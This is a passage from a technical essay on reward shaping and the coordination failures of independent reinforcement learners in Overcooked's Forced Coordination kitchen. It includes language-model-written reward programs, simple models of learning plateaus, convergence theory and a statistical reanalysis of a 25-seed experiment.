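For example, suppose each onion adds 1 to the potential when it is on the shared counter, 2 when it is in the pot cook's hands, and 3 when it is in a pot or a soup. With $\gamma = 0.99$, putting the first onion on the counter earns 0.99, picking it up from there earns 0.98, and loading it earns 0.97. This potential rewards the first handoff, which the standard scheme does not. A supply cook gains nothing by repeatedly putting down the same onion and taking it back, because it earns 0.99 and then loses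 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.99. Delivering a soup removes three onions and lowers the potential by 9, so the delivery earns 11 points instead of 20.

The standard scheme never takes points back, so it lacks this guarantee. In the dish-hoarding example, a supply cook whose partner ignores the counter has nothing to gain under a sparse reward, but a reward for every dish gives it a reason to hoard them.

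Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. Dogan Urgun and Gokhan Gungor summarise the extension in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* as showing that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of the game. The reasoning is the same as for one agent. If the pot cook's policy is fixed, shaping changes the return of all the supply cook's policies by the same amount, so the supply cook's best responses stay the same. The same is true with the roles reversed.

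Unfortunately, this preserves the bad equilibria as well as the good ones. For instance, two cooks who both ignore the counter remain in equilibrium. The equilibrium that training reaches depends on the initial networks and on what the cooks happen to experience, and the theorem covers neither.

Potential-based shaping can still help the cooks find the sequence, because it makes early handoffs look better than other actions. But the effect is temporary. For a pair that never delivers, the true value of a state is $-\Phi(s)$, since the cooks will eventually have to give back all the potential they have built up. Once the critic has learned this, the advantage of putting an onion on the counter is

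$$\underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{\text{shaped reward}} + \underbrace{\gamma\big(-\Phi(s')\big)}_{\text{value after}} - \underbrace{\big(-\Phi(s)\big)}_{\text{value before}} = 0.$$

The encouragement therefore lasts only until the critic's estimates become accurate. This resembles annealing, except that the schedule depends on how fast the critic learns. In both cases, the pair needs to deliver a soup before the encouragement ends.

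### Rewards written by a language model

To avoid designing the shaping by hand, Urgun and Gungor had a language model write reward functions as code. It wrote four programs, received feedback on them, and then wrote four more. The researchers trained new agents on each program using MAPPO and selected programs by deliveries alone, so a program couldn't be selected just because it gave agents more reward.

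Scores in Forced Coordination rose considerably. These are for episodes of 200 steps:

| Reward | Score | Soups delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Default sparse reward | 32 ± 14 | 1.60 |
| Best program, generation 1 | 55 ± 26 | 2.75 |
| Best program, generation 2 | 103 ± 29 | 5.15 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across evaluation episodes, so they measure how much a trained pair's score varies from game to game, not how much results would vary between training runs. Urgun and Gungor do not report the number of seeds.

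This matters more than usual because they picked the best of four candidates in each generation, apparently based on one training run each. When runs of the same learner vary a lot, the best of four will usually beat a single baseline run even if all the rewards are equally good. The rise from 32 to 103 is large enough that the rewards probably did help, but several seeds per reward would have been much better evidence. Extra runs take little time in this game. Rutherford and colleagues report an average training time of about one minute for a PPO run in their version.

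Urgun and Gungor also measured how unequally each program paid the two agents. They call this payoff imbalance. For $n$ agents it is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i<j}|S_i-S_j|}{(n-1)\sum_m |S_m|+\varepsilon},$$

where $S_i$ is agent $i$'s discounted total of shaped reward over an episode and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two cooks, this is the difference between their shaped totals divided by the sum. It is 0 if both earn the same and 1 if one earns everything.

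For the standard account of one soup, ignoring discounting and $\varepsilon$,

$$\Delta = \frac{|14-3|}{14+3} = \frac{11}{17} \approx 0.65.$$

Discounting barely changes the result. Rewarding both cooks for every step lowers it to 0. Rewarding only the cook who acts, and giving no reward for dishes, raises it to 1.

In Forced Coordination, the imbalance fell substantially between generations while the score rose. Urgun and Gungor's explanation is that a reward concentrated on one agent gives the other only weak or noisy guidance, which is especially a problem when the task depends on repeated handoffs. That fits the account above. However, they show the fall only in a plot, as an average over the candidates that passed a minimum score, and the programs differed in many other ways. A low imbalance also isn't enough by itself, since a program could reward both cooks equally for something useless.

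It is also unclear whether the baseline's reward was sparse. A sparse reward contains no shaped points, so its imbalance should be exactly zero, yet according to the caption the plots run from the baseline to the second generation. Either the imbalance curve starts at generation 1 or the baseline included some shaping. Shaping would help explain how the baseline agents managed 1.6 soups per episode, which is a lot for a pair rewarded only for deliveries.

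### A reward tested on new kitchens

Urgun's later study avoids several of these problems. GARDEN gives a language model access to the game's code and training records, lets it run training trials, and has it write one reward program for a family of kitchens. The model developed its program in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and an adapted kitchen called Bottleneck. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which the model had not seen.

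The comparison was with the standard 3, 3 and 5, so both groups had a shaped reward. Each group trained for about 5 million steps with ten seeds, using the same seeds for both rewards. As a percentage of the average score under standard shaping, the results were:

| Kitchen | Standard shaping | GARDEN's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 100.0 ± 3.4 | 158.2 ± 6.8 |
| Counter Circuit | 100.0 ± 4.3 | 152.5 ± 15.8 |

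Here the ± figures are standard errors across seeds, so this is much stronger evidence that the reward caused the improvement. But Urgun ran only one search, and another might have produced a better or worse program. Urgun also kept the standard shaping constant, whereas JaxMARL's own configuration anneals it, and the annealed version might have been harder to beat. The scores are percentages, so they don't show how many soups the agents delivered.

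According to Urgun, the model examined eight games in Bottleneck during the development phase, and agents with the standard reward left the second pot empty in all of them. The model then wrote a draft reward program that took account of what the kitchen needed and shared some of the production points between the cooks. In the recorded games, average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. Urgun doesn't identify which change helped, and the final program may differ from this early draft.

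In Forced Coordination, the baseline result may matter more than the improvement. If one of the ten seeds had scored zero, the standard error would have been at least a ninth of the average, or about 11 points, but it was 3.4. By the same arithmetic, the worst seed must have scored at least 69% of the average. So the standard shaping was enough for every seed to learn to deliver soup, even though it gives no reward for a handoff and only 3 points to the supply cook.

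Those agents used MAPPO and shared their actor's weights, so this is weak evidence about two cooks who learn separately. But it means the lack of a reward for the handoff can't fully explain why independent learners fail.

### Training without any shaping

*CooT* has the clearest comparison of sparse and shaped rewards, although it leaves out Forced Coordination. It tests two methods, HSP and MEP, that train an agent to play with a varied population of partners. HSP gives the partners hidden preferences, while MEP adds a training term that encourages them to behave differently from each other. The researchers trained agents using each method with shaped reward and with only the sparse reward, using three seeds, and scored them with partners not seen in training.

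| Kitchen | MEP, sparse | MEP, shaped | HSP, sparse | HSP, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134 ± 4 | 127 ± 6 | 131 ± 5 | 134 ± 2 |
| Coordination Ring | 5 ± 1 | 40 ± 3 | 10 ± 10 | 41 ± 10 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 6 ± 11 | 17 ± 1 | −2 ± 2 | 29 ± 4 |
| Counter Circuit | 2 ± 1 | 2 ± 0 | 8 ± 5 | 21 ± 2 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13 ± 4 | 23 ± 6 | 42 ± 37 | 55 ± 4 |

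The ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds. Shaping made little difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. In Coordination Ring it raised scores at least fourfold. MEP did very badly in Counter Circuit, even with shaping.

These agents trained with partners that had already learned to play, so they had an easier task than two beginners in Forced Coordination. Two beginners with a sparse reward would probably do worse.

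Bothway Coordination is the closest of these kitchens to Forced Coordination, because the dishes and the serving point are still on one side. HSP's sparse-reward result there, 42 ± 37, is roughly what three seeds would produce if one scored zero and the other two about 63. With shaping, the average was only 13 points higher, but the spread between seeds was about a tenth as large.

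## Why most runs stay at zero and a few succeed

When two cooks learn separately in Forced Coordination, their runs rarely end with a middling score. In the test by Shcherbinin and colleagues, most seeds of every learner scored zero, while a few delivered soup. Three simple models can each explain how small differences between seeds lead to this split, but they give different predictions about what happens if training continues for longer.

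All three models reduce the kitchen to two probabilities. The supply cook passes what the soup needs with probability $p$, and the pot cook uses what it receives with probability $q$. Real policies have thousands of weights and act over hundreds of steps, so these models are illustrations and are not fitted to any experiment. They use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A trap

Suppose a soup is worth 20 points, and trying costs 2 points per cook whether or not the partner does its part. The pair's expected return is

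$$J(p,q) = 20pq - 2p - 2q.$$

Each cook follows the slope of this return in its own probability:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 20q - 2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 20p - 2.$$

The supply cook's slope is positive only if $q$ is above 0.1, and the pot cook's only if $p$ is above 0.1. Each cook therefore benefits from trying only if its partner tries more than a tenth of the time.

If both cooks start with a 0.05 probability of trying, both slopes are −1. Each cook tries less often, which makes trying even less worthwhile for the other, and both probabilities fall to zero. If both start at 0.2 with the same learning rule, the slopes are +2 and the feedback raises both probabilities to one, where the return is 16.

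An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that outcome. The two slopes add up to $20(p+q) - 4$, so if the cooks adjust $p$ and $q$ directly, $p+q$ rises when it is above 0.2 and falls when it is below. The basin of the zero outcome is therefore the triangle where $p+q$ is below 0.2, which covers 2% of all possible starts.

Failure is more likely than that suggests, because untrained networks don't start at random points in the square. Passing an onion takes several correct actions in a row, so an untrained pair probably starts near the corner where both probabilities are close to zero. Whether the starting policies fall inside a basin matters more than the basin's size.

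Shcherbinin and colleagues mapped which starting points lead to cooperation in Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go for it, while either can get a smaller prize alone. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of the 441 starting points on their grid.

The weak part of the trap model is the cost. In the kitchen, waiting is free, but so is putting an onion on the counter. There are a few things the 2 points could stand for:

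- **A penalty per time step.** The standard game has none, and a cook that waited would pay it too.
- **Discounting.** It lowers the value of a late soup, but it doesn't charge for an onion that leads nowhere.
- **The entropy bonus.** It pulls a cook towards random play, not towards passing nothing.
- **A crowded counter.** A badly timed dish can block onions, but this only hurts a pair that would otherwise have delivered.
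- **Shaped reward that the cook gives up.** If a cook can earn points without its partner, then time spent on handoffs has a real cost.

Only the last of these works well, and it depends on how the experimenter sets up the shaped reward. With a sparse reward, the penalty is zero, and so is the threshold. The trap may still describe some runs, but the kitchen's rules don't create it.

### A delay

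Without the cost, the return is $J = 20pq$. Its slopes in $p$ and $q$ are $20q$ and $20p$, which are never negative, so any pair that starts above zero will improve, though this can take an extremely long time.

The reason is that a policy network doesn't store probabilities directly. It produces unbounded numbers called logits, which a formula turns into probabilities. For a choice between two actions, $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the supply cook's logit. Gradient ascent on $a$ gives

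$$\frac{da}{dt} = 20q\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = 20q\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If both cooks start at the same small probability $p_0$, they stay equal and $dp/dt$ is about $20p^3$. The time to escape from near zero is then

$$T \approx \int_{p_0}^{\infty} \frac{dp}{20p^3} = \frac{1}{40p_0^2}.$$

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. A start ten times lower takes a hundred times longer:

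| Starting probability of each cook | Escape time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 25,000 |

A pair that starts at 0.01 spends three-quarters of its escape time getting to 0.02, where its expected return is still only 0.008 points. Soon after that, the return rises sharply. An experimenter who stops the run halfway sees a flat line at zero and can't tell from it whether the pair is trapped or still learning.

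Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced such plateaus in *Ray Interference* to the way these agents generate their own training data. An agent that rarely takes the right action has few chances to learn from it. In a small choice problem where the agent succeeds with probability $u$, they found that learning speed under policy gradient is proportional to $u(1-u)$. When a teacher supplies the right answer instead, it is proportional to $1-u$, and there is no plateau. Their worst plateaus also required interference, where improving at one task makes the agent worse at another because the tasks share weights. Cooks with separate networks can't interfere with each other this way, but passing onions and passing dishes might interfere within the supply cook's network.

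The delay also occurs with a single agent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a simulation of a one-state problem in which an agent with a bad starting policy stayed near a poor choice for about 8 million iterations. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) gives a chain-like problem where learning is extremely slow even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy.

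A single controller has no advantage in the delay model. Suppose one policy chooses both cooks' actions and starts with the same chance $r = p_0^2$ of choosing "pass" and "use" together. The same equations then give $dr/dt \approx 40r^2$ and an escape time of $1/(40r)$, which is again $1/(40p_0^2)$. If shared networks do better in Forced Coordination, the number of learners alone can't explain it in this model. They would need a better starting point or a way to reuse what one cook has learned.

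The actual kitchen is harder than one pass and one use, because a soup needs four handoffs. If the four passes and four uses all had separate logits, the escape time would be about $1/(160p_0^8)$. From a start of 0.1, that is 625,000, compared with 2.5 for a single handoff. This estimate is surely too high, since a cook that learns to pass one onion has mostly learned to pass the next. But it explains why a long sequence with a reward only at the end takes so much longer to learn than a single handoff.

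Logits also make the trap harder to escape for a supply cook that starts at 0.01. When the cooks adjust their probabilities directly, this supply cook can escape if the pot cook starts above 0.19. With logits, the supply cook's probability changes so slowly that the pot cook has to start above about 0.84, or the pot cook's own probability will fall close to zero first.

### A rare discovery

The delay model assumes an exact gradient, which averages over every episode that could happen. A real learner only has the episodes it has played. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.01, the pair makes a soup in one episode out of 10,000. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained for 1 million steps, or 2,500 episodes of 400 steps. At that rate, the chance of at least one soup during training is

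$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2500} \approx 22\%.$$

The other 78% of runs never receive the reward for a soup, so with a sparse reward they have nothing to learn from. Many PPO implementations make this worse by rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues did. In a batch without any reward, the rescaling magnifies the critic's small errors into full-sized updates, and the policy drifts.

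Once a run finds a soup, it becomes more likely to find another. Suppose each soup makes each of the 17 interactions 10% more likely, a change within PPO's usual clipping range for one batch. The chance of repeating the whole sequence rises by a factor of $1.1^{17}$, or about five. The average wait for the next soup falls from 10,000 episodes to about 2,000, then 390, 77, 15 and 3, so the first wait makes up 80% of the total.

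This empties the middle of the distribution. After 2,500 episodes, the runs in this model divide as follows:

| Soups so far | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| One | 12% |
| Two to four | 3% |
| Five or more | 7% |

A run with one soup still looks like a failure, but by its fifth soup it is only a few episodes away from making soup regularly, so very few runs are in between at any given moment. The model assumes that a pair retains what it has learned throughout the 2,000 episodes before its second soup. This is optimistic, because a real pair might lose it to drift and have to start again.

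The way researchers test the agents can make intermediate scores even rarer. Shcherbinin and colleagues evaluated their cooks with greedy action selection, in which each cook always takes its most probable action. A cook that passes an onion 40% of the time and waits 60% of the time in training will then never pass one from that position. It scores zero, though it would sometimes have delivered soup if it had sampled its actions as in training.

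The rare-discovery model is the delay model with samples instead of exact gradients, so the two are compatible. The rare-discovery model seems more realistic for PPO in this kitchen.

### How shaped reward helps one cook or holds it back

Shcherbinin and colleagues' environment originally returned only the sparse delivery reward, and PPO couldn't learn Forced Coordination within 1 million steps. They added the shaped reward at half weight for all their reported runs. Most seeds still failed, so shaping must have helped some pairs more than others.

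Shaping helps most by shortening the sequence before the first reward. If both cooks earn points when an onion goes into a pot, they need one handoff to get a reward instead of four. Shaping can also help by training only one cook. When the cooks start at different probabilities, $p_0$ and $q_0$, the escape time in the delay model is about $1/(40p_0q_0)$. Raising the pot cook's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore makes the escape time ten times shorter, even if the supply cook hasn't improved.

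The danger is a habit that earns partial credit but produces no soup. Suppose the supply cook either passes what the soup needs, with probability $p$, or takes a dish for 3 points and stands there holding it. Its return and the slope are

$$J_{\text{supply}} = 20pq + 3(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J_{\text{supply}}}{\partial p} = 20q - 3.$$

Passing now increases the expected reward only if the pot cook uses what it gets more than 15% of the time. Shcherbinin and colleagues halve the shaped reward, but they also split the soup's 20 points between the cooks, so the threshold is still 15% (1.5 out of 10 instead of 3 out of 20).

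The pot cook has no such alternative, so its slope is $20p$ and it keeps improving as long as it receives something. But if both cooks start at 0.05 and adjust their probabilities directly, the supply cook stops passing altogether by the time the pot cook's probability reaches 0.06. The pot cook then receives nothing and stops learning.

The trap model left out this loss. Whether it exists in an experiment depends on when the code rewards a dish. If the code rewards every dish, agents can develop the habit from the first step. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available, in line with earlier work. In Forced Coordination, agents can't make soup without cooperating, but a carelessly designed shaped reward can give them a non-cooperative way to earn reward.

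Annealing the 3 points to zero also removes the threshold. By then, though, the supply cook may pass so rarely that the run, while no longer trapped, would still take a very long time to succeed.

### Which coordination problems need penalties

Research on independent learners began with much smaller games. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compared agents that learn only the value of their own actions with agents that also observe what their partners do. Both kinds settled into an equilibrium, but not always the best one. Observing the partner helped surprisingly little, because the agents still chose each action by its average value against the partner's recent behaviour.

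Their penalty game shows the problem. Two agents each choose among three actions. Two matching pairs of actions earn a reward of 10, a safe pair earns 2, and mixing up the two good pairs brings a penalty. If the penalty is 100, both good actions have a low average reward during early random play, and the agents almost always settle on the safe pair. As the penalty shrinks, they find the good pairs more often.

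Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tested several algorithms on such games, running 500 trials of each. Ordinary independent Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, found a best pair in every trial when the penalty was zero. With a penalty of 100, it succeeded in 97% of trials after the researchers had carefully tuned its exploration. In the climbing game, which has large penalties around its best outcome, it succeeded in only 16%. They also found that changing a single exploration setting could turn success into failure.

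Forced Coordination has none of the penalties that make good actions look bad in the matrix games, but it is still hard because random cooks almost never make a soup. With sparse rewards, nearly everything earns zero, so good actions look no different from any others. In the penalty game, by contrast, random players hit a best pair in two of every nine attempts.

The name for good actions looking bad is relative overgeneralisation. It happens when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against whatever the partner might do. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example without any negative payoffs:

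| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Play b | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Play c | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.3 |

The best outcome is for both learners to play a, but c has the highest average reward, so they drift towards c and get 7. This can happen without a penalty, but some safe alternative has to give a reward. Wei and Luke add that each agent needs at least three actions. The trap model gives each agent only two, so it isn't a case of relative overgeneralisation, even though it has a good and a bad equilibrium.

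With a sparse reward, only soup earns points in Forced Coordination, so relative overgeneralisation can't explain the failures. With a shaped reward it can, if one cook can collect points whatever its partner does. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tie the problem to negative rewards for partial coordination, which is a narrower account than Wei and Luke's. They also suggest that tasks played out over time may avoid it by splitting one difficult joint choice into several easier ones. The counter splits the handoff in a similar way, because an onion stays where the supply cook put it. A pot cook with only a 1% chance per step of picking it up will do so within 100 steps about 63% of the time.

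Matignon and colleagues list five problems that stop independent learners from coordinating. They apply to the kitchen unevenly:

| Problem | What it means | In Forced Coordination with a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Two equally good joint policies clash when the agents mix them | Minor, since each cook can see what the other has done |
| Non-stationarity | The partner's learning changes what an agent's actions lead to | Always present |
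| Stochasticity | The game itself is random | Absent, since only the policies are random |
| Alter-exploration | The partner's random actions disturb learning | Present, and worse in a long sequence |
| Shadowed equilibria | Leaving the best equilibrium can cost more than any departure from a worse one | Absent, since the worst return is zero either way |

Alter-exploration adds up quickly over the 17 interactions needed to make a soup. If each interaction has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random action, only about 17% of attempts will have no random actions. Many of these random actions only cause delays, but they make it harder for either cook to learn which of its own actions helped.

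People most often blame non-stationarity, and the models show more precisely when it does harm. In the trap, if the supply cook moves from 0.05 to 0.2, the pot cook's slope changes from −1 to +2, so trying the handoff goes from a mistake to the right choice. In the delay model, where passing is free, the same change raises the slope from 1 to 4. The slope never changes sign there, so a partner's learning can change the value of a handoff but can't make trying worse than waiting.

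Non-stationarity therefore looks like a secondary cause here. It can still slow learning, because the critic's predictions lag behind a partner that has just improved. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that PPO's clipping reduces the problem by blocking very damaging updates. When they removed clipping, performance was poor on all six StarCraft maps they tried, and a lower learning rate didn't make up for it.

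### What the convergence theorems leave open

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* that policy gradient converges with high probability to a stable Nash equilibrium if it starts close enough. An equilibrium is stable if, from every nearby joint policy, the agents' gradients taken together point back towards it. The guarantee is local because a game can have several equilibria, each with its own basin of attraction, and because an unlucky series of noisy updates can push a run out of a basin however close to the equilibrium it starts.

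Applied to the models, the condition separates the trap from the delay. Near the zero outcome, the quantity that has to be negative is

$$p\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} + q\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial q}.$$

In the trap this is $40pq - 2p - 2q$, which is negative for small probabilities, so zero is stable and attracts nearby pairs. In the delay model it is $40pq$, which is positive. Making no soup is still a Nash equilibrium there, but it isn't stable, and the pair leaves it very slowly.

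Games in which every agent receives the same reward have a stronger guarantee. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a class of games that includes these, independent policy gradient gets close to some Nash policy from any start. But two cooks who ignore the counter are already close to a Nash policy. For a pair in the delay model at 0.01, neither cook could gain more than 0.2 points by changing alone, yet their return is about 20 points below the best.

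Real policies use logits, which also matters. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022) studied the same class of games with such policies in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*. Their bound on the number of updates grows with $1/c^2$, where $c$ reflects the probability the agents give to their best current actions. A $c$ ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger, as with the escape time in the delay model. This is only an upper bound, so learning may be faster. They found no limit on how small $c$ might get. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) likewise notes that ordinary independent policy gradient can converge very slowly.

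None of these theorems strictly covers two PPO networks playing Overcooked. They assume that each policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, not a neural network, and Giannou and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. If only the acting cook receives the shaped reward, the cooks also no longer share a common reward, so the stronger guarantee may not hold.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies another learning rule in a game with a defection equilibrium. It shows that the learning parameters can influence which equilibrium the agents reach only when there are several. In Forced Coordination, making soup and making none are both equilibria, so changing how the agents learn might lead them to make soup. Shcherbinin and colleagues tried this with corrections that account for the partner's learning.

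### Train for longer and count the successes

The models make different predictions for the share of successful seeds as training continues. A single failed run can't distinguish between them, because a trapped pair and a slow pair both score zero.

To roughly compare the three explanations, we assume that 15% of starts lie outside the trap. For the delay, we assume that the starting probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.1, and that 1 million steps are enough for pairs that start above 0.05. For rare discovery, we count a run as successful once it has made five soups.

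| Training steps | Trap | Delay | Rare discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 15% | 7% |
| 4 million | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| 10 million | 15% | 40% | 89% |

Changing these assumptions would change the exact percentages but not the pattern. More training doesn't help failed runs in the trap model, but it turns them into successes in the other two.

The test is fair only if nothing but training length changes. The simplest approach is to continue the same seeds and record the share of successful runs at several checkpoints. If the experimenter stretches the annealing schedule to match the longer run, the cooks also get more shaped reward, which could itself raise the share of successes. Policies that have become almost deterministic will also stop making discoveries, so the share of successes will level off as if the runs were in a trap. Measuring how random the stalled policies still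 are would reveal this problem.

Learning curves averaged over seeds are less useful, because the mean can rise smoothly whether every seed improves a little or seeds succeed one at a time. *OvercookedV2* (2025) plots the mean and standard deviation over 10 seeds in Forced Coordination, which partly helps to distinguish these cases. If every seed scores either zero or the same high value, the share of seeds that succeed is $m^2/(m^2+d^2)$, where $m$ is the mean and $d$ is the standard deviation. Scores for each seed would be better because they would not require this assumption.

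With 25 seeds, a rise from 15% to 30% is about four more successful runs, which could easily be luck. A tenfold increase in training gives a clearer result. If the share of successful runs does rise, the timing of the successes can help distinguish a delay from rare discovery. Under rare discovery, a run that has failed for 10,000 episodes has the same chance of a first soup in the next thousand as a new run, about 10%. Under a delay, the pairs with the best starts succeed early, and each further success takes longer to arrive.

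## Measuring success across seeds

The usual summary statistics are badly misleading when most runs fail, so this section goes through the May 2026 experiment by Shcherbinin and colleagues in full.

### The 25-seed experiment

Shcherbinin and colleagues compared five learners, all built on the same IPPO code with separate networks for each cook, and trained every pair for 1 million steps:

- IPPO itself, with nothing added
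- own-only, which adds a correction for how a cook's current policy affects its own later learning
- peer-only, which adds a correction for how it affects the partner's later learning
- Meta-MAPG, which adds both corrections
- a timed version, which runs Meta-MAPG for the first 500,000 steps and plain IPPO after that (the authors call it "handoff", but it has nothing to do with passing onions)

All five learners ran on the same 25 seeds, and for each seed they started from identical network weights. These runs all used the half-weight shaped reward and the equally split delivery points. Plain PPO failed to learn the kitchen in earlier attempts without shaping, but the researchers give no scores or seed counts for those attempts.

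About every 25,000 steps, they tested each pair over 50 episodes with greedy action selection. These are the returns from the final test:

| Learner | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 3.10 | 9.23 | 0 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Own-only | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Peer-only | 4.77 | 22.91 | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Meta-MAPG | 2.71 | 8.76 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
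| Timed | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

Every learner scored zero on at least 19 of its 25 seeds, since the 75th percentile is zero in every row. Four IPPO seeds reached the paper's success threshold of 3. Peer-only scored 117 on one seed and at or near zero on the other 24.

### What the averages hide

Peer-only has the highest mean, but one of its 25 seeds supplies 117 of the total return of about 119. Without that seed, its mean is about 0.09 and it drops to fourth place. The published standard deviation also contains hardly any information about the other seeds, because one score of 117 and 24 zeros would give 22.93, almost exactly the same figure.

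A bootstrap interval doesn't fix the problem with the mean. The bootstrap draws many new samples of 25 from the observed returns, with replacement, and measures how much the mean varies between them. About 36% of those samples would leave out the seed that returned 117. The resulting 95% interval for the peer-only mean is roughly 0 to 14, and IPPO's mean falls well inside it.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticised the mean and the median as summaries of reinforcement learning results. A few outliers can dominate the mean, and the median doesn't change even if nearly half the tasks score zero. They recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It works well for their main use, pooling runs from many games, but in Forced Coordination it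 discards the runs of interest. With 25 seeds it drops the best six, and no learner here had more than six seeds above zero, so all five interquartile means are zero.

Suppose that successful seeds score 100 and the others score zero:

| Success rate | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| 80% | 80 | 100 | 100 |

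Improvements in the success rate don't change the median while the rate is below 50%, or the interquartile mean while it is below 25%. The mean does change, but a mean of 20 could come from a learner that succeeds on some seeds and fails on the rest, or from one that scores 20 every time.

The same difficulty occurs in other kinds of training. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), repeated runs on the hardest task clustered around 0.09 and 0.80. The interquartile mean was 0.56, which is typical of neither cluster, and its 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.81.

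Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value, and publishing the result of every run. Either would work here.

### What a return of 117 means

The game's own score goes up 20 points at a time, so no pair can finish on 117. The evaluation must have included the shaped reward, but the paper doesn't explain how the two cooks' points were combined.

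The maximum returns give a clue, because all five are multiples of 0.75. Half weight reduces the usual 3 points for loading an onion or taking a dish to 1.5, and averaging over the two cooks reduces them to 0.75. On the same basis, picking up a soup is worth 1.25 and delivering it is worth 10. One complete soup then adds

$$3(0.75) + 0.75 + 1.25 + 10 = 14.25.$$

Eight soups earn a return of 114, and four more rewarded steps, such as loading three onions and taking a dish for a ninth soup, bring the total to 117. The returns of 33 and 34.5 both fit two soups plus some unfinished work. If the researchers had added the cooks' rewards instead of averaging them, 117 would mean four soups, but the smallest possible reward would be 1.5 and no single game could end on 0.75.

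So the best pair probably delivered eight soups in 400 steps, worth 160 points in the game's scoring. That is competent play, though well below this kitchen's limit of 20 soups. The best IPPO pair probably delivered two. These counts are a reconstruction, and the paper describes the rewarded steps as "onion pickup, dish handling", which doesn't quite match the usual list.

The multiples of 0.75 also suggest that the 50 test episodes were all the same game, and so provided no more information than one. An average over 50 different games would rarely be a multiple of 0.75, yet all five averages were. The kitchen has no randomness of its own, and greedy cooks always do the same thing in the same state, so every episode is an exact repeat unless the starting positions vary.

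### Which seeds count as successes

The paper uses two success thresholds for this kitchen. Its configuration table gives 3.0, but the full experiment calculated success rates using an outdated threshold of 0 from a pilot run, so any return above zero counted as a success. The authors point this out and direct readers to the means and the distribution of returns instead. Their count of four successful IPPO seeds uses 3.0.

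A threshold of zero is too low. Own-only's figures are consistent with two seeds at 0.75 and 23 at zero. Its success rate would then be 8%, even though the two pairs counted as successes would have only loaded one onion or taken one dish in an entire game.

But 3.0 is also too low, since a seed can reach it with four small rewarded steps, while a delivery alone is worth 10. The published statistics are detailed enough to check whether this matters. For IPPO, the mean and standard deviation imply that the squares of the 25 returns add up to about 2,370. The best seed contributes 34.5², or about 1,190. The other 24 returns add up to only 43, but their squares must add up to the remaining 1,180, which is possible only if one of them is close to 34. That leaves less than 10 points for the last two "successful" seeds combined, so neither can have delivered a soup in the final test.

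The same arithmetic for Meta-MAPG gives one seed at 33, another near 32, and almost nothing from the rest. The number of seeds that pass therefore depends on the threshold:

| Learner | Return of at least 3 | At least 10 (one soup) | At least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Own-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer-only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta-MAPG | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shcherbinin and colleagues conclude that IPPO finds cooperation more reliably, while peer-only produced the best single pair. They call the signal "fragile" and say it isn't evidence that Meta-MAPG beats IPPO. But the claim that IPPO is more reliable still looks too strong, because its lead over Meta-MAPG consists of two pairs that apparently made no soup.

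### How much 25 seeds can establish

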